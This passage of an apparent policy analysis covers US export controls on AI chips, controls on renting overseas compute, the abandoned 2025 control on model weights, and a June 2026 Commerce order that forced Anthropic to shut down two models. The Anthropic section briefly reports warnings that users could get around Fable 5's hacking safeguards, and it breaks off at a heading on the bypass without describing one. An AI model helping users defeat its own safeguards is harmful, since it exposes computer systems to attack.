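The shortage of chips may still have encouraged particular techniques. For running models, SemiAnalysis cites processing many requests together and splitting the stages of the work among different machines. But DeepSeek's cost advantage is smaller than some comparisons suggest. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

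American companies have more compute than Chinese ones partly because they spend more, so the gap isn't all evidence that the controls work. U.S. private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's, according to The Next Web's account of the Stanford report. McGuire replies that Chinese cloud companies invest less mainly because they can't buy the chips. That is plausible, but some of the difference would probably exist without the controls.

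China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, but has had 10 percent of AI compute since 2022. This suggests that China would have had considerably more compute without the controls. The comparison is rough, because the revenue figure covers all of Nvidia's products and American demand would have grown quickly in any case.

Models released in 2025 and early 2026 are weak evidence of how Chinese companies will manage once their supplies of foreign-made chips and memory are gone. Nvidia legally sold slightly modified versions of its best chips to China until late 2023. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire, and foreign memory kept production going after that.

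Chinese companies also got chips despite the controls. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, its regulations no longer explicitly barred sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, McGuire told Schneider. BIS closed that gap with emergency guidance around the beginning of June 2026. Only the sellers know how many chips they sold this way, because they didn't need to apply for licenses. Because of these sales, smuggling and chip rentals, recent Chinese models don't show what China could do under strict controls.

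Some Chinese progress also comes from distilling American models, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the abilities that Chinese companies develop with their own compute, talent and data from those that they derive from the United States. If distillation explains much of the narrowing of the gap, Graylin and Rosenwasser are wrong to treat it as a sign of self-sufficiency, but chip controls alone also can't preserve the American lead. No one has measured how much distillation contributes.

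The OpenRouter figures are weak evidence of ability. They cover one service whose users can easily switch to a cheaper model, and they leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from an American company. Customers often choose a model because it is cheap and good enough. Chinese companies look much weaker when measured by revenue. The six leading ones earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

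Heavy use of Chinese models does not mean that China has plenty of chips, because anyone can run an open-weight model on their own hardware. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia chips. The usage figures are better evidence for Graylin and Rosenwasser's claim that Chinese models are gaining influence abroad. Singapore, for example, based its national model on Alibaba's Qwen.

### The cost to American companies

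The chip industry's main economic argument against the controls is that sales to China pay for research in the United States. The largest single loss in the public record is Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on its H20 chip, which had few buyers outside China.

Nvidia loses less on its main products than the value of the Chinese orders it misses. McGuire points out that the company can barely keep up with American demand, so if it can't sell a chip to a Chinese company, it can usually sell it to someone else. This would change if demand fell.

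The effect on research is harder to estimate. Nvidia's spending on research and development rose from $7.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, even as the controls tightened. It might have spent more with unrestricted sales to China, but the AI boom elsewhere outweighed the loss. Smaller chip companies and equipment makers without such strong demand may have had to cut back more.

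Repealing the controls would not bring back all the lost revenue, because the Chinese government now limits purchases too. The longer-term risk for Nvidia is that Huawei uses its protected home market to improve its chips and software and then competes for customers in other countries.

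## Controls on rented computing power

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced AI chip may still be able to rent one in another country. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, would use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data center in Jakarta. An Indonesian telecommunications company was buying the chips. BIS would presumptively have denied a license to ship them to Shanghai, but U.S. export rules did not generally forbid INF Tech from using them over the internet.

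### Why renting was legal

In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity is a service. The provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user, so the service is not subject to the EAR.

The opinion left providers with few duties. They still exported if they sent controlled software or an unpublished manual to a customer, and Americans still could not knowingly help certain missile, chemical or biological weapons programs, even by providing a service. But providers did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and they did not become exporters when a customer sent its results abroad. The company had told BIS that it couldn't see which software its customers ran.

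Companies could export some computers under a license exception only if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even remotely. BIS also decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud service that spread each customer's work over many machines, because nobody could tell which machine a given person was using.

In 2014 BIS applied the same reasoning to software. A foreign customer who runs a program on an American server sends in data and gets results back, but never receives the program. According to BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), this is therefore not an export of software, even if the customer is a foreign government using encryption software that it would need a license to download. DeButts (2014) counts this as the agency's third opinion on cloud services.

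These opinions became much more important after October 2022, when BIS began to restrict AI chips. A year later BIS tried to stop Chinese companies from building data centers outside China. From November 2023 a seller needed a license to send advanced chips to almost any country if the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The example in BIS's regulation was a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad. A Chinese company could not freely buy chips for its own data center in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to the Chinese one.

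### The 2024 proposal and the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with the potential to help hackers. The department relied on emergency powers and two presidential orders, not on the EAR. The proposal would have given the government a record of who was renting, but it would not have forbidden renting to Chinese companies or covered foreign providers independent of the American ones. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked one of the two orders in January 2025.

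The Biden administration made a more ambitious attempt in its last week with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule limited where large numbers of chips could go and controlled the weights of some models. According to Miller & Chevalier, one of its aims was to restrict China's access to computing power in offshore data centers.

The rule divided the world into three tiers. The first tier included the United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan and Germany, and faced few limits. The third tier included China and the other arms-embargoed countries, for which BIS would presumptively deny applications. The second tier included nearly every other country, such as Poland, India and Singapore. BIS would presumptively approve applications for each of these countries until it reached its limit of 790 million TPP for 2025 through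 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders up to the equivalent of roughly 1,700 H100s per buyer each year did not count toward the limit.

A company could get more chips by having BIS approve it as a data center operator. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes two kinds of approval. A "universal" approval let companies from the first tier build in many countries under one authorization, while a "national" approval covered a single country. According to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations, a company with universal approval could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the first tier and had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

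The rule could have reduced renting by Chinese companies because it favored large operators that had accepted security conditions and limited how many chips everyone else could hold. But it would have restricted sales to well over a hundred countries to deal with customers from a few. Industry and some U.S. allies protested. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It objected that the rule burdened American companies and treated friendly countries as second-class partners.

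### What remained after May 2025

BIS issued guidance with that announcement, including the warning about Huawei's Ascend chips and a policy statement on training AI models. Under the policy statement, a seller might need a license for chips going to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider that already had the chips might also need a license before using them this way. The guidance also listed warning signs of diversion, such as a data center that can't show it has enough power and cooling for the chips it has ordered.

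This did little to restrict ordinary rentals, because even when a cloud provider knows that its customer is a Chinese AI company, it will seldom know that a particular model is meant for a weapons program.

The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also made it unclear whether Chinese companies could again buy chips for their own data centers abroad. The rule had moved the 2023 license requirement for the most powerful chips to another section of the EAR and made it part of the new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters wondered whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too.

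On May 31, 2026, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that its decision had never covered sales to companies with headquarters or parents in China. In *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, Wise, Leonard and Young (2026) advised exporters to trace each customer's ultimate owners and to check whether disclosing past sales to BIS might reduce their liability. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials denied there had ever been a gap. But BIS had taken more than a year to make its position clear, and exporters were unsure enough to ask.

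The guidance concerned chips that Chinese companies bought. It did not change the position of those that only rented.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Some members of Congress wanted to give BIS explicit power over the renting of computing power. The provisions of ECRA that give the agency its powers do not mention use over a network. The *Remote Access Security Act*, which Representative Mike Lawler introduced in April 2025, would add remote access by foreign persons to the activities that BIS may control.

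The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's page tracking the bill. Senator David McCormick had introduced a version in the Senate in December 2025. The House bill was still in committee in August 2026.

The bill would only give BIS a new power, and BIS would still have to decide which customers and how much computing power to control. In November 2026, BIS made those decisions without waiting for the Senate.

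### How section 744.24 works

The rule that took effect on November 19 added section 744.24 to the EAR. The section requires a license to export, reexport or transfer an advanced chip if the sender knows that the chip will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to certain customers. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country in group D:5, in practice mostly Chinese ones. The section doesn't require a license for a cloud service. BIS reviews applications case by case.

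This makes the rule an end-use control, like the older ones on chips for missile programs. It doesn't contradict the 2009 opinion, because renting out chips is still a service, but the provider may need a license to get or keep the chips. The law firm Wiley similarly writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely reversing it.

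BIS attached the control to chips, which let it rely on powers it already had but also limits what the control can cover. A chip that stays in the United States is never exported, so section 744.24 does not seem to reach a data center in Virginia that rents to a Chinese company. The Remote Access Security Act could fill that gap. The section applies to data centers in any foreign country, although CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) described the affected data centers as being in arms-embargoed countries. Chips for those countries already needed a license.

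The control covers the chips in ECCN 3A090 and the computers that contain them, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It would apparently not cover a data center that used only H20s, which could matter to a Chinese company that wants to run an already trained model.

**Customers.** Whether a customer is covered depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Alibaba's subsidiaries in Europe are covered, but a start-up founded in Singapore by Chinese citizens would not be, unless it had a Chinese parent. The control also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a reseller in a third country.

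**Knowledge.** As with other end-use controls, having reason to know is enough to trigger the control. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. In 2009, BIS told cloud providers that they didn't need to ask about a customer's nationality. Nationality is not the same as ownership, but a provider that still follows that advice and asks nothing about its customers takes a serious risk.

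**Changes of use.** The EAR treat a change in how someone uses an item as a transfer, even if the item stays in the same building. A Malaysian company that bought chips to serve local banks may therefore need a license to rent them to a Chinese AI company, even though it took no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster adds that companies cannot use the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of U.S. parts. The license requirement still applies to a controlled American chip after it has been built into a foreign-made server.

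**Linked data centers.** BIS adds together the computing power of data centers that operate as one by sharing resources, balancing work among themselves and copying data. If a Chinese customer rents 400 H100s at each of two separate sites, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, below the threshold of 12 million. If the sites are linked, the total is about 12.7 million, and the operator needs a license.

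Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest. That could be sensible compliance, but it shows a weakness in the threshold. A Chinese company might rent just under the limit from each of ten unconnected providers. It could then run ten copies of a trained model or ten separate experiments, though it could not easily train one large model that way.

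### The exemption for recommender systems

The control does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops and social media use to choose products or videos for each user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption benefits Chinese retailers and video apps that serve customers abroad, and the data centers that host them.

This control will be hard to enforce. Recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips, and some Chinese companies, notably ByteDance, develop both. A customer could rent several thousand chips for a video app and use some of them at night to train a language model. This change of use could require a license, but the provider might not notice it. Many providers still can't see what their customers' programs do, a problem the company raised in its 2008 letter to BIS. Providers could monitor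 power use and network traffic, which follow different patterns in training than in serving recommendations, but a customer expecting this could try to disguise its work.

### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

An exporter calculates aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of each chip. Exceeding the threshold of 12,000,000 takes 758 H100s or H200s, or about 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

Dividing the threshold by 16 gives the speed of the whole cluster for 16-bit numbers:

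12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second

In ninety days (7,776,000 seconds), the cluster could perform at most 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, a typical figure, the total is about 2.3 × 10²⁴.

For comparison, DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model from December 2024 took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. A cluster of 758 chips provides 1.64 million chip-hours in 90 days, or 59 percent of what V3's training took. The cluster could complete the same training in about five months.

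A customer just below the threshold could therefore have trained one of the best Chinese models of 2024, but not a leading model of 2026. The cluster would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. Better training methods will let customers below the threshold train more capable models over time. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, which is at the slow end of published estimates, then a year from now the cluster could train a model that matches V3 in less than two months.

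BIS says it wants to restrict computing power that companies could use to train *or run* advanced models. Even 757 H100s could serve a model to many thousands of people or generate a large amount of text for training another model. But BIS could not lower the threshold much without requiring licenses for many ordinary business customers.

### Existing services and the dispute over their legality

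Data centers that were already providing this much power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise, BIS says, they "face future export restrictions". If INF Tech used all 2,300 chips in the Jakarta data center, their combined TPP of about 83 million would be far over the threshold. At the same 40 percent efficiency, a customer of that size could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, nearly seven times as many as a customer at the threshold.

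The threat of *future* restrictions may reflect a legal difficulty. If a data center keeps serving the same Chinese customer with the same chips, it is hard to identify a new export or transfer that needs a license. But the operator will eventually want newer chips, and BIS can refuse to let it have them.

BIS and some export lawyers also disagree about whether such services were lawful before November. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. Wiley writes that U.S. export controls did not previously bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in countries to which exporting the chips would have required a license. BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls".

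The providers have the better argument in most cases. BIS had stated its view in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, and many companies presumably relied on it. BIS also described the November rule as "establishing new restrictions", which would have been unnecessary if the old ones already covered ordinary rentals.

The government could make a stronger case about some large deals. Since November 2023, the license requirement has applied to chips sent abroad "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. If a Malaysian company ordered a thousand chips to give one Chinese customer exclusive use of them for years, the government could argue that the chips were for that customer from the start. The 2009 opinion doesn't settle this question. It concerned a provider's service, not the earlier sale of the hardware, and BIS warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. Services that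 knowingly supported weapons programs or military intelligence could also have broken older rules.

The answer matters most to the companies that sold the chips. If the chips needed a license when they left the United States, the sellers could face penalties for deals they and their lawyers had considered legal.

### Licenses for five more countries

The November rule sets a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The requirement also covers transfers within each country and applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

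The five-country requirement does not apply to chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as someone files regular reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get new chips without the license that a Malaysian competitor needs. BIS can investigate and punish American companies more easily, which is a reasonable ground for treating them differently, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage. They still need a license under section 744.24 to provide Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount of computing power.

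The requirement is a much smaller version of the Diffusion Rule's second tier. It covers five countries instead of more than a hundred and sets no national limits on quantity. The same November rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it. In August 2026, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations still included the Diffusion Rule's conditions for approved data centers.

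BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule could face import restrictions, tougher license requirements or a lower status under U.S. export rules. BIS could add companies involved in evasion to the Entity List.

### Responses

The limits were partly expected, since Bloomberg had reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department was drafting a license requirement for Malaysia and Thailand. That month Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips, partly to show Washington that it was acting against diversion, but it still ended up on the list. In August 2026, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported that restrictions on remote use could mean more compliance work for cloud providers and data centers in Southeast Asia.

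In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Companies usually ask BIS what an unclear provision means, so its staff may have to explain a text that others drafted.

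The timing also suggests political pressure. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before over his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. The Information reported on November 12 that the department was finishing the rule, and that the rule could help it answer its critics. The rule was unlikely to be a response to a new discovery, because BIS had known for years that Chinese companies could rent chips abroad.

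Morrison Foerster advised companies to comment on the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. Both are hard for an operator to apply when its customers' use changes from day to day. A customer might rent 500 H100s for most of the month and 1,000 for a few days before launching a product. That customer would exceed the threshold if BIS counts peak use, but not if it counts the average. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, less than a month before existing services need licenses.

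## The control on model weights, 2025 to 2026

A company that rents computing power still has to train a model, but it can skip that step, the most expensive one, if it gets the weights of a finished model. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for its limits on chips, therefore also added model weights to the Commerce Control List, under the new ECCN 4E091. This was BIS's first attempt to control model weights, and BIS abandoned it before any company had to comply.

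### What the entry covered

BIS applied the entry to the unpublished "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Parameters, or weights, are the values a model learns during training. BIS classified them as technology (the E in 4E091), so the rule on deemed exports applied. BIS waived that rule for permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 first-tier partner countries. A Chinese engineer with a permanent job at a Californian AI company could therefore have kept working with its weights.

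Sending the weights abroad would have required a license for every destination. BIS would have presumptively denied applications for recipients headquartered outside the first tier. A license exception would have let first-tier companies receive weights anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, if they stored the weights securely. An American company could have copied its model to its own data center in Singapore, but a Singaporean company normally could not have received the same weights.

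The rule put no new limits on using a model through an interface. BIS wanted foreign customers to be able to keep using the best models while the weights stayed in places it trusted.

### Counting to 10²⁶

The list entry included a worked example of how to count operations. For each piece of training data, a simple model makes a prediction, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. It then works out how to adjust the weights, which takes about four more operations per weight. This gives a total of six:

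Training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of data points

For a language model, the data points are tokens. A model with 1 trillion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would have needed 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would have been just over. Later training such as fine-tuning also counted, so another 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning would have made the first model subject to the control.

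Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights add to the count. The developers of three open-weight models have published the necessary figures:

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3% |
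| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.0% |

Chip records offer a rough check on such figures. The 2.79 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 would allow 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed. The compute figure for V3 implies that the chips ran at about a third of that speed, which is plausible. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s running at 40 percent of maximum speed.

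Leading American companies seldom publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took more than 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was therefore close to the compute used for the largest models when BIS wrote the rule, and at least one company passed it within weeks. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year from that point, the largest models of late 2026 would have taken roughly 5 × 10²⁷ operations, or 50 times the threshold. Actual models may differ a good deal from this projection.

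### Published weights and the moving threshold

BIS left open-weight models out of the control entirely. It also allowed developers to build on them. Someone who trained a published model further could add up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25 percent of the training operations if that was more, without bringing the result under control. (The explanatory text gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.)

Like the 2015 proposal on hacking software, this treatment favored publication over confidential transfer. A company needed a license to send its weights privately to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish them to the whole world.

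BIS also meant to stop controlling closed models once open ones had caught up, since there would be no reason to steal a model weaker than one that could be downloaded. Officials or exporters would identify the most capable published model using a combination of common benchmarks, then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. That estimate would become the new threshold, and closed models trained with fewer operations would be exempt.

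Suppose matching the best open model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer need a license. If researchers later found a way to match the open model with half the computation, the threshold would stay at 3 × 10²⁶, because BIS specified that better methods should not lower it.

BIS wrote in its explanation that closed models less powerful than the best open one would be exempt, but the list entry compared amounts of computation. If the best open model could be matched with only 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the exemption would have no effect, because the control started at 10²⁶. An older closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would still need a license, even if the open model was better. As the table suggests, efficient Chinese models could have made this a practical problem.

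An exporter could classify its own model using guidance from BIS, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor) and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling. Either way, someone had to choose the benchmarks. That choice could have determined whether a company needed a license, because benchmark results can differ by months, as they later did for Kimi K3.

### Storing weights abroad

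The license exception required foreign storage sites to meet security standards based on those for the U.S. government's most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. An independent assessor had to certify compliance every year. Server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either a constant guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country could not enter the data center without an escort.

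Operators had to store the weights on machines that no other organization used and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If someone could still extract the weights within six months at the permitted rate, the connection could offer only a narrow set of functions, such as answering prompts.

Copying a model with 1 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, over six months requires about 63,000 bytes per second. A chatbot that writes 60 tokens a second for each user, at four bytes per token, would exceed that rate with 265 simultaneous users. A speed limit low enough to prevent theft would therefore have shut down any popular service, which explains why BIS allowed faster connections with restricted functions.

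These storage conditions had a later deadline than the rest of the rule, January 15, 2026.

### Foreign models trained on U.S. chips

BIS extended the control to foreign models through a new foreign direct product rule. The chip rules depend on whether a factory's essential equipment came from U.S. technology. For weights, BIS treated the data center as the factory and its advanced chips as the equipment. If the chips were subject to the EAR, so were the weights of any closed model above the threshold produced there. Further training on other chips did not change this.

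A Brazilian company that trained a closed model in São Paulo with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia chips would have needed a U.S. license to send the weights to a partner in Argentina, even if no American had worked on the model. A French company could have used the license exception to send its model to a German customer with secure storage.

This was a broad claim of jurisdiction, but without it American companies could have avoided the control by training models abroad. The claim gave foreign developers a reason to look for chips outside U.S. control. Few such chips existed in early 2025, and BIS later said that even Huawei's Ascend chips were probably subject to the EAR.

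### Why BIS controlled closed weights and spared open ones

BIS argued that weights were the hardest part of a model to replace. Competitors can often find a model's architecture in published papers or work it out, but producing new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of training. Someone with the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, for example, chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

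BIS also stressed that a leak would be permanent. Anyone can copy a file of weights and send it around the world instantly. A developer can close the account of a customer who misuses an interface, but a terrorist group that obtained the weights would keep the model's full abilities. BIS gave the permanence of a leak as its reason for a presumption of denial.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

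For open models, BIS said the benefits of publication outweighed the same risks "for now" and promised to keep watching. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. Publication also let small research groups study a model's safety and develop defenses against AI-assisted attacks, and small companies had used open models to build some of the leading translation programs.

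That reasoning holds for the models of early 2025, but it depends on open models staying behind closed ones. If a company had published the weights of a model as dangerous as those BIS wanted to restrict, the rule would not have stopped it, and would also have lifted the controls on comparable closed models. The court decisions on encryption code suggest that a ban on publishing weights would have faced a First Amendment challenge.

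### Is compute a good proxy for capability?

American chip and technology companies "widely panned" the Diffusion Rule as a whole, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. The control on model weights had its own problems, including its reliance on compute.

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and cited research showing that more compute generally produces a better model for a given architecture, but architectures and training methods change. On January 20, 2025, five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, although training V3 had used about 3 percent of the threshold amount of compute. R1 was exempt because DeepSeek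 published it, but the rule would not have covered a closed model with the same abilities and training either.

More training compute does not guarantee a better model, even within one company. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model.

A fixed threshold also misses more models of a given ability as training methods improve. Even if the compute needed for that ability fell by only two-thirds a year, a developer in November 2026 could have matched a January 2025 model at the threshold with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. BIS could have lowered the threshold only by issuing another rule.

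In BIS's defense, a developer sets its compute budget before training begins, so it can tell by then whether it will need a license. Developers can't test a model's abilities until the model exists, and the results depend on the choice of tests. BIS also said it would consider better measures as they became available. Compute is a sensible way to pick out models for closer examination, but a much weaker basis for presumptively denying a license, because it does not show whether a particular model can help anyone build a weapon.

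### Distillation, theft and Chinese open models

The rule did not control interfaces, so a foreign company could still have distilled a closed American model. BIS anticipated part of this problem. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations spent training it.

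For example, a company might train a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of them on answers from a closed American model that had itself been trained with 2 × 10²⁶. The new model's total would be at least 2.4 × 10²⁶, so it would need a license. But a developer could keep the closed model's answers below a tenth of its training, and distillation can be effective with far less. The developer might not know how much compute had gone into the closed model. It could also avoid the control by publishing the new model's weights. The counting rule governed only what happened to those weights, so it didn't stop a Chinese company from distilling a model for its own use in China.

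Theft was central to BIS's argument for the control, yet a license requirement does little to stop a thief. The storage conditions could have helped, but they applied to weights that companies sent abroad and did not require an AI company in San Francisco to protect the original copy on its own servers. A spy who stole that copy would break the export rules as well as other laws, which might add to the charges if the spy were caught.

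Strong Chinese open-weight models also reduce the value of the control. An American model's weights benefit a buyer in China only to the extent that the model is better than the best free one. The control can therefore protect only that lead of some months, though even a short lead may matter for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

### Removal, and what is left

The Commerce Department decided in May 2025 not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the entry for model weights stayed in the regulations. Until November 2026, the rule was still legally in effect, and companies relied on instructions in a press release to ignore it.

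GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release's promise not to enforce was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The department had argued that the promise was only the first step toward a formal repeal. BIS had sent a rule for White House review in February 2026, apparently to repeal parts of the Diffusion Rule, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

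The November 2026 rule on rented computing power removed ECCN 4E091, as Morrison Foerster notes. BIS said in the same rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", so there is no record of how BIS would have judged an application for weights, or of whether companies could have met the storage conditions at a reasonable cost.

Without the entry, no list-based control applies specifically to closed weights. If they are U.S. technology and fit no other entry, they are presumably EAR99, the category that covers most ordinary commercial goods. An American company could then apparently send its best model to an unlisted private company in Shanghai without a license, although it would need one to send a single H100 chip. Companies have strong commercial reasons not to do this, and the general rules on embargoed countries, listed buyers, weapons programs and military intelligence still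 apply.

The storage conditions are gone as well, so an American company can keep weights in a foreign data center with whatever security it chooses. A foreign model no longer comes under the EAR merely because its developer used American chips. BIS can still use chip licenses to set conditions on the models that buyers train, as it did for the H200. It can also control a particular model by writing to its developer, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, five months before it removed the list entry.

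## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a license before any foreigner could use two models from the AI company Anthropic. It lifted the requirement 18 days later. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, would have left foreigners free to use closed models through an interface.

### Three days on the market

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was so good at hacking that the company kept it from wide release. The announcement led to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. The order required agencies to set up a voluntary system for AI developers to show their most advanced models to the government before releasing them.

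On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had automatic filters meant to block requests for help with hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

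Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic, warned the White House that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration had asked Amazon for feedback, according to a person familiar with the discussions cited in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). On June 12, senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged the company to withdraw the model. Amodei assumed there had been a misunderstanding and defended the safeguards.

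The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

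Lutnick had not forbidden Americans in the United States to use the models, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else. Under the EAR, a French student in Boston on a visa is a foreign person and a French colleague with permanent residence is not, even though both might use the same office network. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have stopped the student. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once, so the company turned off both models for everyone.

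The shutdown was worldwide partly because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners. The company has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If it can identify foreign users next time, it might respond to a similar letter by cutting off only them.

Politicians abroad took the shutdown as a warning about relying on American technology. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament and former armed forces minister, said British researchers had been studying the model and hospitals had been piloting it.

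### Two accounts of the bypass

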